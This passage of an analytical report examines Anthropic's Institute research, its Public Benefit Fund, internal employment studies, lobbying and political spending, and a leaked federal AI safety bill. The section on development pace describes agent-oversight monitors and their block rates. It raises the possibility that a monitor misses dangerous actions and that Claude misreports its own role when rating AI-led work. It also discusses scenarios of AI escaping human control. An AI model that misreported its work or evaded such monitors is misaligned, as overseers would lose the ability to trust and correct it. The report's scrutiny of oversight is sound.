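The same is true of the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, which the company announced on 18 October in *Investing in the public benefit* (2026). If shareholders approved, Anthropic would commit 5 per cent of its shares to the Fund, and the board could add another 2 per cent for every 50 per cent rise in the company's value above a set baseline. For comparison, Amazon, one of the largest outside shareholders, held 14.6 per cent after the company went public. Anthropic said that the Fund and earlier pledges would together dedicate roughly 20 per cent of its shares to the public good, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit'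 fund* (2026). Those pledges include a promise by the co-founders, including Clark, to give away 80 per cent of their wealth.

The Fund is a company wholly owned by Anthropic, not an independent charity. Anthropic said it chose this form so that it could switch between kinds of giving, such as large donations to nonprofits and direct payments to particular groups, possibly including workers affected by AI. This form leaves Anthropic in control, at least until it adopts rules that give someone else a say. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Proposes Putting 5% of Shares Into Public Benefit Fund* (2026) reported that, more than a week after the announcement, Anthropic had not settled who would govern the Fund or receive its money. Anthropic does not appear to have given Clark a role in the Fund.

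Anthropic has committed not to use any of the Fund's shares for lobbying or political giving, in the United States or abroad. It can still pay for lobbying from its ordinary income. The ban also does not clearly prevent the Fund from supporting a nonprofit that campaigns for the same laws as Heck's team, or from paying for a study that her team later cites to Congress. Anthropic has published no comparable rule to keep the Institute's work separate from lobbying.

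## What the Institute has published

In its May agenda, the Institute asked how to measure the overall speed of AI research and development, and which measurements might give early warning of recursive self-improvement. In mid-September 2026, Anthropic published a first answer, *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Frontier labs are the companies that build the most advanced models. The piece is in the Institute's section of Anthropic's website, but Anthropic wrote it in the name of the whole company.

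### The pace of AI development

Anthropic proposed three measures and gave its own figures for them:

- how much of AI research and development AI itself performs
- how well the company oversees its AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own
- how the company allocates its computing power

For the first measure, Anthropic borrowed a scale from the research group Epoch AI that resembles the levels for grading self-driving cars. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, describes the scale and the method. At the lowest level, AL0, AI plays no part in a task. At the next levels it assists people, then collaborates with them. At AL4 it leads, and a person gives a high-level instruction and then only supervises. At AL5 it works without human involvement.

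The rating had four steps:

1. Anthropic sampled about 15,000 model-development tasks from its internal records for July 2026, including Slack messages.
2. It sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail, with 378 at the finest level.
3. Claude investigated how staff did these tasks and how much AI contributed.
4. A separate Claude model decided which level of automation applied.

By this method, Claude led about 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. It did none of the measured work entirely alone. AI was at least a collaborator in more than 90 per cent of that work.

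The headline figure depends heavily on where the rater draws the line between collaborating and leading. If AI collaborated or led in at least 90 per cent of the work and led in 26 per cent, then at least 64 per cent fell just below the line. If the rater wrongly put one in eight of those tasks there, the true share of AI-led work would be 34 per cent. If it instead wrongly counted a third of the AI-led tasks as such, the true share would be 17 per cent. Neither error would require a gross misjudgement, because there is no sharp boundary between "mostly supervising" and "working together".

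This is why it matters that Anthropic's own models did the rating. Claude did much of the work, reconstructed how it was done, and graded the result. Two models from one family may well share blind spots, so the second is a poor check on the first. The records could also favour AI, because an agent logs everything it does, while a researcher who rejects a bad idea in their head leaves no record in Slack. And the index is supposed to warn people if AI development is slipping out of human control, when they would least want to rely on an AI system's account of its own role. There is no evidence that Claude misreported anything, but people could check its ratings by grading a few hundred of the same tasks without seeing them. The rate of agreement would be more useful than more precise figures.

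The rise since February, from under 1 to 26 per cent, is more convincing than the level itself. If Anthropic used the same rater for both months, a constant bias would affect both figures and could hardly explain the rise. Part of the rise could still come from the scale, because many tasks may have been just below the threshold in February and crossed it together after a modest improvement in the models.

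Anthropic reported on two kinds of monitor for overseeing agents. One checks what an agent is about to do and can block or change it. In August it blocked about 0.002 per cent of more than a billion decisions, or roughly 20,000. The other examines what agents have already done. Each week it flags about 100,000 transcripts for further checks and sends the 50 or so with the highest priority to human reviewers.

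Anthropic deserves credit for publishing that last ratio, which is awkward for the company. The blocking rate is harder to interpret. It would be low if the agents behaved well, but also if the monitor missed most of the dangerous actions they tried. Distinguishing between the two would require planting dangerous actions and counting how many the monitor caught.

Anthropic measured how its computing power was split between AI development and safety research from 13 to 20 July. It warned that safety research usually needs less computing power than training a frontier model, so safety's share understates the effort. The caveat is fair, but it also makes the share a weak test of whether a company takes safety seriously. One week is also a small sample, since Clark had said that Anthropic reallocates much of its capacity every week.

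Outsiders cannot check any of these figures from public information. Anthropic says it will bring in evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. The evaluation group METR has since made its own estimate of the acceleration, but it reports in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

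Some of Anthropic's work on this subject comes from outside Clark's unit. On 4 December the company's chief science officer published its record of pretraining loss, which measures how well a model compresses text after the first stage of training. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) responded to OpenAI's chief scientist, who had released the same data for OpenAI in November. Loss has an advantage over the September index because calculating it does not require a model's judgement. But it does not reflect reinforcement learning, the second stage, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. A company could therefore make its models far more useful for AI research without changing the loss.

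### "When AI builds itself"

The September index followed a longer paper on recursive self-improvement, *When AI builds itself*, which Marina Favaro and Clark wrote under the Institute's name. The website The State of AI dates it to 4 June 2026. Favaro and Clark asked how close AI is to designing and developing its own successor. They concluded that AI cannot do this yet, but that it could become able to sooner than most institutions are ready for.

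Favaro and Clark begin their public evidence with METR's measure of how long a task AI can complete half the time, judged by how long the task takes a person. Claude Opus 3 managed tasks of about four minutes in March 2024. A year later Claude Sonnet 3.7 managed an hour and a half, and a year after that Claude Opus 4.6 managed 12 hours. Favaro and Clark wrote that progress is speeding up, with the length now doubling every four months instead of every seven. Their three examples don't show this, since the length grew more than twentyfold in the first year and eightfold in the second. Three models are too few to establish a trend either way, and the claim rests on METR's full public series.

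The internal evidence is newer and harder to check. Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic merged into its main codebase in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The State of AI warned against restating this figure as 80 per cent of engineers having moved to agents. The paper measured code, not how many engineers work in a particular way.

The paper also reports the eightfold rise in code that Clark described on Odd Lots, comparing how much a typical engineer merged per day in the second quarter of 2026 with 2024. Its introduction, probably by mistake, compares the same quarter with 2021 to 2025, which cannot give quite the same multiple because output had already begun to rise in 2025. Favaro and Clark said that eightfold is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity and not quality.

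A staff poll gave a lower figure. In March 2026, 130 people on Anthropic's research teams estimated how much they produced with Claude Mythos Preview, then the company's strongest model, compared with no AI. The median estimate was about four times as much. Favaro and Clark thought the true figure was somewhat lower, citing METR's finding that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

Other tests did not rely on people's impressions. In one, Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible without breaking it. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speedup. The size of the speedup depends on how inefficient the original code was, so the 52-fold result is weak evidence of how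 much faster real training became. The models can still be compared with one another because they all started from the same code.

In another experiment, Claude agents worked on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. The researchers scored each method by how much of the gap it closed between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 per cent of the gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000 in computing costs.

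The agents designed all the experiments, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. Automated trial and error needs a clear numerical score, which most research lacks. The agents also spent perhaps ten times as many hours as the two people did. Their result did not carry over cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells.

Judgement about what to do next was the hardest ability to measure. Anthropic found 129 moments when its researchers, working with Claude, had taken an unhelpful detour. It gave various models the work up to that point and had each propose a next step. Another Claude model, which had the record of how the session ended, compared each proposal with the researcher's choice. It rated Claude Opus 4.5's proposal better in 51 per cent of the comparisons and Mythos Preview's better in 64 per cent.

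These percentages are easy to misread because the test deliberately used moments where the person had chosen badly. Anthropic repeated it on 127 moments where the person had chosen well, and the models won only about 20 per cent of the time. This second result, reported in a footnote rather than the main text, is good evidence that the judge was not simply biased towards Claude's suggestions. It also shows that the models were still well behind a researcher who was choosing well. If the judge is reliable, the improvement from 51 to 64 per cent is real progress on the harder set.

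The paper is partly an advertisement, and its claims will appeal to customers who buy Claude to write software. Favaro and Clark called Anthropic's engineers among the best in the world and reported that an automated Claude reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of the company's chat service. They also reported that Claude made more than 800 fixes in April that an engineer thought would have taken a person four years.

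But Favaro and Clark also published material that was unhelpful to Anthropic's marketing. They wrote that many staff thought Claude's code was worse than human code as recently as late 2025, and that people were struggling to review code as fast as Claude produced it. One employee described days when "nothing I do matters". They warned that occasional misbehaviour in today's models could compound as models build their successors, until people lose control. They also thought it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing AI development, an idea that later became part of the company's policy proposals.

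Outsiders can check the public benchmarks and repeat the speed test on different code, but the logs, the poll and the researchers' sessions belong to Anthropic.

### Employment at Anthropic

On 16 October 2026, ten days before Anthropic filed publicly to sell shares, its economists released a study of the company's own workforce. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) examined how AI had changed work and hiring there, on the theory that a company that uses AI heavily might show what is coming elsewhere. Anthropic published the study under the label "Economics", while Dominguez (2026), in *The Agent Workforce Kit*, credits it to "four researchers at the Anthropic Institute". Both can be right if the economics team still belongs to the Institute, but the study's web page gives only the team's name.

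The researchers used data that outside economists almost never get: personnel records, logs of AI use, calendars, Slack messages and the scorecards that managers fill in after job interviews. They also interviewed 17 employees.

Their most quoted finding is that, by August 2026, the agents that employees direct worked six hours for every hour that employees worked. In the research departments the ratio was 19 to one, according to a summary on a Korean programmers' forum, *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026). The ratio adds up the time of agents running side by side, as the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿 explained in *看完Anthropic内部工作报告，真替应届生捏把汗* (2026). Three agents working for one hour count as three hours. A ratio of six does not mean six times the output, since some agent hours may produce less than others.

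Reports differ on when agents overtook people. *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, from Tencent's technology news service 腾讯科技, puts it in March 2026, counting both agents that employees direct and agents that run by themselves. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says AI Agents Cut Its Entry-Level Hiring* (2026) relays the Guardian's account, which gives May. The later date may leave out the agents that run by themselves.

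Output also rose, with commits (saved batches of code changes) per engineer reaching 5.1 times their December 2025 level. To find out how much of such growth came from AI, the researchers compared 192 engineers who had adopted agents with 74 who had not. The adopters' code output grew much more afterwards, and engineers later deleted or reversed code by agents no more often than code by people. Wilmers and colleagues also followed the same employees over time, so the result can't be explained by adopters always having been more productive. But people may have adopted agents just as they began projects that needed a lot of code, and the researchers acknowledged that the timing of adoption was not random.

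Claude spent about 80 per cent of an interactive session waiting for a person to reply, according to both Dominguez and the Korean summary. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, instead describes the figure as the share of delays that come from waiting for people. Either way, human attention had become the bottleneck. Even employees in non-technical jobs would need half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. Staff spent 22 per cent of their time managing agents, up from 10 per cent, and the median employee spent 20 per cent more time in meetings than a year earlier.

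These are odd results for a company that sells a labour-saving product. The software engineer Hochstein (2026) also noted in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* that the study never discusses whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. If most of what agents could do in those idle hours is not worth having, the business loses little while they wait.

The finding on junior staff drew the most attention outside the company. Between early 2025 and 2026, the junior share of new technical hires fell from 27 to 9 per cent, and the junior share of all technical staff fell from 21 to 14 per cent. Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026) points out that these are shares, and that the company tripled in size. If a technical department had grown from 100 people to 300 with those shares, its junior staff would have doubled from 21 to 42. New hiring looks worse for beginners, because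 Anthropic would have had to triple its technical hiring to take on as many juniors as before.

AI may not explain the whole fall. A company that has become rich and famous can attract experienced people who would once have turned it down, and it may prefer them for reasons unrelated to Claude. But the researchers did have some direct evidence that AI played a role. Job adverts for juniors dropped especially sharply after December 2025, and junior numbers grew more slowly in roles that used Claude for more complex work. In an April survey, about a third of managers in machine learning and a fifth in software engineering said they had hired fewer people because of AI. That is a large minority for such a new technology, but most managers did not report cutting back.

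Anthropic is also an unusual employer, so its experience may not predict what happens in the rest of the economy. It makes Claude, its staff try new versions before anyone else, and much of its work is programming, which Claude is especially good at. A hospital or a builder may see quite different effects. The researchers' claim that Anthropic "could be a leading indicator" is a reasonable hypothesis, but confirming it would require data from other firms.

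The figures on junior hiring were awkward because they fit the fear that AI will eliminate the entry-level jobs where many careers begin. The May agenda had raised the same problem, asking how people would become experts if AI took over the tasks they used to learn from. According to 腾讯科技, the study also conceded that measures a single company can take, such as moving staff to other jobs, will not solve it. Yet the same figures gave investors evidence that Claude could replace paid labour. Outside researchers quoted by the Guardian questioned the study's motives and framing so close to a stock market listing, and Anthropic did not answer the newspaper's request for comment. The timing is a reason to be suspicious of the study's emphasis, but it does not make the hiring figures wrong. A company that wanted only to impress investors could also have left out the findings about idle agents and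 extra meetings.

Nobody outside Anthropic can verify the figures, since they come from confidential personnel files. Other companies could apply the method to their own records, and Dominguez sells a kit for doing so. Similar patterns there would be better evidence about the economy than a second look at Anthropic's data.

### What staff and the public expect

On the same day, Anthropic released *The AI expectations gap*, also under Economics. It compares what Anthropic's staff and the American public expect from AI. According to 爱范儿, staff expected AI to be able to do 75 per cent of their own work in four years. The outlet gives a figure of 28 per cent for ordinary American workers, but it is unclear whether they expected AI to be able to do 28 per cent of their work or 28 per cent of them shared the staff's view. The two figures are directly comparable only if the first reading is correct.

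Part of the gap may reflect how much of Anthropic's work is programming. Anthropic's staff have also seen unreleased models, which is a good reason to trust their forecasts more than the public's. But they chose to work at a company that expects powerful AI soon, and many stand to gain if it arrives. People who doubted the forecast would have been less likely to join. The survey doesn't show how much of the gap comes from what staff know and how much from who Anthropic hires.

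An independent pollster could repeat the survey of the public, but only Anthropic can poll its staff, and the employees who did not reply may have been less excited than those who did. The result suited the company because it presented its employees as more farsighted than the public, though it would look much less flattering in 2030 if the public turned out to be right.

Anthropic's other large survey of the public, the Anthropic Public Record, covered 51,993 Americans in November and December 2025, before the Institute existed. Anthropic recruited them through the polling company YouGov and weighted the answers to match the census. State samples ranged from 1,902 people in New York to 232 in Alaska, and state margins of error ranged from 2.6 to 9.1 percentage points. Anthropic plans to repeat the survey regularly.

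In a survey Anthropic paid for, only 15 per cent of respondents trusted AI companies to decide how the technology is developed and used, while 43 per cent trusted independent experts, according to *Anthropic Survey*, a summary by the news site Leodex. More than 70 per cent wanted the government to play a part in regulating AI. The low trust reflects poorly on all AI companies, including Anthropic. But the support for regulation helps Anthropic, which has been asking for it, so a sceptic might reasonably look first at how the questions were worded.

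### Economic scenarios

Anthropic's researchers have been much less precise about the future of the economy than about their own workplace. In a paper on sharing the gains from AI, Anthropic cites economists whose models range from modest productivity growth to a doubling of output while wages collapse. Korinek, who now works at the Institute, and a co-author built the model in which wages collapse. Such a wide range gives governments little to plan around, though it probably reflects accurately what economists know.

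*When AI builds itself* offers three scenarios of its own:

- **Progress stalls**, perhaps because of limits on computing power or energy, and today's AI spreads through the economy. Even then, a company of 100 people could increasingly do the work of 1,000.
- **Efficiency gains compound** while people still choose the direction of research. The same 100 people could do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000.
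- **AI builds its own successors.** Favaro and Clark did not try to predict the economy in this case, beyond saying that it is hard to know what happens if human labour stops being competitive.

They considered the first unlikely and thought the evidence pointed to the second. They gave no probabilities and no figures for wages, unemployment or growth. The multiples are also much larger than anything the paper measured. Even the mildest scenario has each person doing ten times as much. Anthropic's researchers, who had the company's best model and every incentive to use it, estimated that they were doing about four times as much, and Favaro and Clark thought that was too high. The scenarios help a reader think through what might happen, but they have little support as forecasts.

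The paper gives one reason to expect slower change outside the laboratory. When one part of a process speeds up, the slowest parts still limit the whole, a principle computer scientists call Amdahl's law. Anthropic found this when its engineers could not review code as quickly as Claude wrote it. Elsewhere the slow parts include clinical trials and elections, which more intelligence does not shorten much.

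Evidence from the present economy shows less disruption than the scenarios describe. In July 2026, Peter McCrory, who co-wrote the employment study, summarised 18 months of the company's economic research and wrote that "we don't see significant impact" of AI on the American labour market so far. Fortune (2026) contrasted this with Dario Amodei's warning a month earlier that the technology might inherently cause lasting job losses. Unemployment was 4.2 per cent in June, a rate that the Federal Reserve associates with full employment. Outsiders can check that figure, but not the company's records of how people use Claude.

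McCrory's conclusion was awkward for Amodei, the chief executive, who had been asking governments to prepare for mass unemployment, but it does not refute him, because he was describing the next few years. It was less awkward for the company, which has more to fear from laws that protect existing jobs than from good news about employment. The paper on sharing the gains cites early evidence, some of it McCrory's own, that employment has grown more slowly for entry-level workers in the occupations most exposed to AI. A slowdown confined to that group could easily be too small to notice in a national average.

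Wilmers, Massenkoff and McCrory later looked for that kind of change in other firms. For *Working with AI*, published under Economics on 23 November 2026, they conducted 66 interviews with people at 58 companies that use Claude. The interviewees described few layoffs but reduced hiring, which matches what the economists had found at Anthropic. They also said the most valuable uses of AI often involved reorganising jobs around it.

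This makes Anthropic's experience look less peculiar, but all 58 companies were customers, so a firm that tried Claude and gave up would not be among them. People may also be polite when a supplier asks about its own product. These interviews can show how a change happens, but not how common it is. If firms are adjusting by hiring fewer people, layoff counts won't reflect it, and people looking for their first job will be the first to notice.

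## How the Public Policy team works

Unlike the Institute, which publishes most of the work it is known for, Heck's team does much of its work in private meetings. The best public record of those meetings is the lobbying report that Anthropic has to file with Congress every quarter. The report lists the company's lobbyists, the bills they discussed and the total cost, but Anthropic does not have to disclose its position on any bill.

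### Staff and offices

Anthropic does not appear to have published a headcount for the Public Policy team, so outsiders can count only its registered lobbyists. Anthropic (2026) named seven in its first-quarter report, three of them new, and Anthropic's *Lobbying Report* (2026) for the second quarter lists the same seven. Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, submitted both reports.

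The lobbyists come from both parties, judging by their past jobs listed on Legilist, a website that copies federal lobbying records. Benjamin Merkel was President Biden's liaison to the Senate, and Justin Maturo and Brian Peters worked for Democrats in the House. Jared Powell was chief of staff to the Republican congresswoman Cathy McMorris Rodgers. Mary Croghan served in the first Trump administration, and Leah Graham served in George W. Bush's. Cimino worked for the House Financial Services Committee from 2007 to 2012, but his entry does not show which party he worked for.

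Anthropic also pays outside lobbying firms. Fierce Government Relations' *Lobbying Registration* took effect on 1 November 2025, about two weeks after David Sacks accused the company of fear-mongering. The firm assigned six people to Anthropic, including a former special assistant to President Trump and a former policy director for Elise Stefanik, a Republican congresswoman. By January 2026, another firm, Aquia Group, had reported receiving $240,000 from Anthropic over four filings, according to congress.wiki. Hiring well-connected Republicans was a sensible response to a hostile White House, but it did not prevent the break with the Pentagon four months after Fierce's registration.

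Neither Heck nor Clark is a registered lobbyist. Employees have to register only if they spend at least a fifth of their time lobbying, so a senior manager can meet officials fairly often without registering. This leaves a large gap in the public record. Anthropic's first-quarter report listed Pentagon procurement and the supply-chain risk designation among its subjects, but named only the House, the Senate and the White House as places its lobbyists had contacted, although Heck and Dario Amodei had met Hegseth at the height of the dispute. The list probably covers only contacts by registered lobbyists, and neither Heck nor Amodei is registered.

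Anthropic planned to open the team's Washington office in spring 2026, but it does not seem to have disclosed how many people work there or where its policy staff outside the United States are based. It regularly deals with foreign governments and has formal agreements with Britain and Australia. In August its former general counsel moved into a job coordinating with governments abroad, according to Law360's *Anthropic Appoints New General Counsel*.

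### Standing positions

The company sets out what it wants from governments on a web page, Anthropic's *Policy*. Four of its positions take up most of the team's public case:

- **Transparency.** Developers should have to publish their assessments of catastrophic risk and summaries of their safety tests. Besides California's SB 53, Anthropic has supported New York's RAISE Act, Illinois' SB 315 and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.
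- **Export controls.** The United States should strictly limit foreign sales of advanced chips and of the machines that make them. Anthropic also wants protection from distillation, in which a competitor trains its own model on the outputs of someone else's.
- **Energy costs.** AI companies should pay for the power lines, substations and higher electricity prices that their data centres cause. Anthropic has promised to do this for its own. It also wants faster permits for geothermal, gas and nuclear projects.
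- **Federal rules.** Developers of the most capable models should have duties that go beyond disclosure, and the government should fund its own experts to test models.

Most of these policies would burden Anthropic less than they would burden someone else. It already publishes risk reports, so a transparency law would mainly affect developers that don't. Chip controls hurt Chinese competitors, and faster permits would help Anthropic build data centres. The pledge on electricity prices is an exception, because Anthropic has agreed to pay costs that households would otherwise share. None of this settles whether the positions are right, and Anthropic's early disclosure is also consistent with a sincere belief in disclosure.

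Anthropic's lobbyists cover more subjects than the company listed for Heck's team in March. That list left out jobs, which the company presented as a question for the Institute. But the lobbyists had already worked on jobs in the first quarter, when they talked to Congress about a bill to create a commission on the future economy, along with the budgets of the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Labor Statistics. By the end of June they had added the Workforce Transparency Act and the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act.

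Some of Anthropic's lobbying subjects came directly from the Pentagon dispute. In the second quarter the company lobbied on two bills about military AI and on renewing the Defense Production Act, which Hegseth had threatened to use against it. It also began lobbying the Commerce and Treasury departments, which were not in its first-quarter report.

### Spending on federal lobbying

Anthropic is both the filer and the client in these reports, so the amounts are its own spending on federal lobbying. They don't include its work on state laws such as SB 53. The figures for 2025 and the first quarter of 2026 come from the filings. The second-quarter figure, $1.97 million, comes from The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington*.

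| Quarter | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| January to March | $360,000 | $1,560,000 |
| April to June | $920,000 (amended from $910,000) | $1,970,000 |
| July to September | $1,010,000 | no comparable figure |
| October to December | $840,000 | due in January 2027 |

Anthropic spent $3.13 million on lobbying in 2025, more than four times the $720,000 it spent in 2024. It spent even more in the first half of 2026, as Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) reported. Anthropic now spends more than OpenAI, which reported $1 million in the first quarter, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026), and $1.2 million in the second. It also spends more than Nvidia, the main supplier of AI chips, but less than the largest technology companies.

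Some published totals for Anthropic's lobbying spending don't match its filings. The Washington Examiner's *AI giant's lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration* puts the last quarter of 2025 at $1.1 million, but Anthropic reported $840,000. The newspaper probably added the fees of outside firms, which a company is already supposed to include in its total. The difference matters because, by the company's figures, spending fell that quarter as its relations with the White House were getting worse, then nearly doubled in the next quarter.

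A similar problem affects the third quarter of 2026. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), by the watchdog group POGO, found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on lobbying, up 23 per cent from the second quarter. That growth rate implies about $6.1 million for the second quarter, but the three companies' own figures add up to only $4.4 million. POGO seems to have counted differently, so its total can't be used to extend the table, though its report does suggest that spending kept rising.

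### Political giving

Anthropic spends less on lobbying than on other political activity. By September 2026 it had given $40 million, in two payments of $20 million, to Public First Action, a group that supports AI regulation. That is more than eleven times what the company spent on federal lobbying in the first half of 2026. Earle (2026), in *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress*, describes the group as a super PAC, a political committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates.

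Public First Action's best-known investment was the $3 million it gave to a committee backing Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, as part of a $10 million effort by groups affiliated with Anthropic. Leading the Future, a rival group linked to OpenAI, campaigned against Bores, and he lost to another Democrat. Public First Action also spent about $100,000 on an advertisement for Representative Nikki Budzinski, who had written that government oversight of AI was essential. As of September, it still had most of its money.

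In April 2026, Anthropic registered its own political action committee, AnthroPAC, which can give directly to candidates, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026). Employees fund it and may each contribute up to $5,000 a year. It is meant to support both parties.

Personal gifts by the company's leaders count toward neither total. Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in July, in *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC*, that Dario Amodei gave $1 million to a super PAC that campaigns for AI safeguards. Reed Hastings, the Netflix co-founder who sits on Anthropic's board, and his wife have given more than $20 million to Democrats in recent years, and Republicans may not be very reassured that the money was personal rather than the company's.

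Brendan Steinhauser, who runs an AI safety advocacy group, told POGO that "all of the money" was on the side of no regulation, but Anthropic's $40 million is an exception. According to Earle, some members of Congress suspect that Anthropic wants rules because they would hold back its competitors. The former diplomat James Andrew Lewis made the same argument to him. Outsiders could test that suspicion against the October bill, which showed in detail the rules Anthropic would write for itself.

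### Cuéllar's move from the Trust

Anthropic named Cuéllar its first Chief Global Affairs Officer on 4 August. He had been a justice of the California Supreme Court and, until July, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a foreign policy research institution. He had also co-led a 2025 study that informed SB 53, Dastin reported.

Relations with the White House were clearly one reason for the hire. Cuéllar had worked for President Obama, but a spokesperson described him to Dastin as a consensus builder, and his tasks include finding common ground with the Trump administration. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic names global affairs chief to lead AI diplomacy*, connected the appointment to the Pentagon's blacklist and to fights over export controls. Anthropic, which wanted strict limits on chip exports, had itself received an order that temporarily stopped it from selling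 its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models to foreigners. The government lifted the order after Anthropic added safeguards, according to Baeza Garcia.

Since January Cuéllar had also been one of the four members of the Long-Term Benefit Trust. He resigned to take the job, and Anthropic said the Trust would choose his successor by its normal process. The Trust elects most of the directors who supervise management, and in his new job Cuéllar reported to one of the managers, Daniela Amodei. Trustees are supposed to have no financial stake in Anthropic, and a trustee who hopes for an executive post has something close to one, though nothing suggests that Cuéllar was lenient with the company as a trustee. A waiting period between the two jobs would reduce the worry about conflicts of interest, but Anthropic's announcement did not mention one.

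It is unclear how the appointment affected Heck's job. Anthropic has not announced a new title for her or said whom she now reports to. She probably remains Head of Public Policy and reports to Cuéllar.

Heck's record is also hard to separate from the company's. Under her, the team has lobbied on a larger scale than ever and put a detailed federal proposal before lawmakers. But when the proposal drew criticism in October, Cimino and Dario Amodei gave the public response.

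### The Advanced AI Framework

That proposal is the Advanced AI Framework, which Anthropic has been promoting to federal and state lawmakers since June. It starts from the premise that transparency is "not sufficient" for the worst dangers. It covers three such dangers: models that help people make biological weapons, models that carry out cyberattacks, and AI systems that escape human control.

The framework would require the developers of the most capable models to test for these dangers, bring in independent evaluators, and keep disclosing their risk assessments and safety incidents. Anthropic also asks governments to pay for better defences against biological and cyber attacks, and for ways to limit the damage when one succeeds. Anthropic wrote the framework mainly for the United States but intended other countries to adapt it.

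This went further than SB 53, under which a developer mostly reports on itself. But "engage independent evaluators" could mean giving evaluators the power to hold back a model, or only having them write a report about it. Clark's remarks on Odd Lots in June about outside approval of new models would have led a listener to expect evaluators to have that power.

### The leaked bill

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft of a federal law that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. A company spokesperson confirmed it and said it put the framework's proposals into legislative form, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The evaluators in the draft could not approve or reject anything. The process would work like this:

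1. Evaluators register with the Commerce Department and periodically assess an AI company and its models. The company may pay them, provided the payment does not depend on the result.
2. An evaluator who finds an imminent danger reports it to the department within 72 hours of completing the assessment.
3. If the department wants to block the model, it petitions a federal court and makes its own detailed case.
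4. The court decides "without deference" to the department or the evaluator.

The court could block a model only for a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. Stanciuc (2026) explained in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that these thresholds match those in California's SB 53. But SB 53 is mainly a reporting law, so its high threshold limits what a company must disclose, whereas the draft's limits when anyone can stop a model.

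The draft would also override state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting by frontier AI developers, including SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, all of which Anthropic had supported. It would leave state laws on child safety and civil rights in place. Cuéllar oversaw a policy operation that was asking Congress to override a law his study had helped to shape. Anthropic had always said it preferred a federal rule, so this is less inconsistent than it looks. The important question is whether the federal rule would be at least as strong as the state laws it replaced.

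Safety advocates thought it would not. They compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the House in July by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, gives the closest comparison. Both bills require outside evaluators and override much the same state laws, but the FRONTIER Act includes standards and licensing for evaluators, whereas Anthropic's draft would let them certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the least demanding audit at the lowest price. His objection is serious because the companies would choose and pay their own evaluators.

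Nathan Calvin, the general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the draft made him "viscerally angry". He objected to its instructions for the court, which would have to consider the harm a blocking order might do to the developer, its users and the public, but was not told to consider the harm of leaving a dangerous model in use. The draft would also prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending models because of catastrophic risk. Calvin concluded that it would probably make an order against a frontier model harder to get than it is now.

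Other critics worried that the rules could become outdated. The draft would never allow the Commerce Department to set standards for evaluators or define what counts as a safe model, so any tightening would need another act of Congress. Hashim contrasted this with Clark's recent statement that full recursive self-improvement might arrive in 2027. If Clark, who heads the Institute, is right, the policy team was proposing a law that could be out of date within about a year of passing. Hashim also counts Bores among the critics, though groups affiliated with Anthropic had spent millions trying to get him elected only months earlier.

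There is a good argument for some of what the advocates disliked. Anthropic had just spent months fighting an administration that a federal judge in California found had unlawfully punished it for speaking out. A government that can block a model without persuading a court could use that power against a company it dislikes. That risk justifies a role for the court and perhaps its refusal to defer, but not telling the court to weigh only one side's harms or letting evaluators certify themselves. Hashim also said the draft had better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security, models that escape containment and automated AI research.

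The draft is poor evidence for the theory that Anthropic wants regulation to crush competitors. A company with that aim would have asked for expensive licences and demanding audits, and Anthropic asked for neither. It seems more likely that Anthropic was protecting itself from the government, which is how Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, read the draft. He thought it was stronger than the FRONTIER Act in some ways and weaker in others, and not clearly better than passing no law, because it would remove state laws.

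Anthropic conceded one point within days. Cimino wrote that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and would change, and suggested that later proposals would address some other complaints. He did not promise licences for evaluators or a different test for the court. Anthropic does not appear to have published a revised text by early December.

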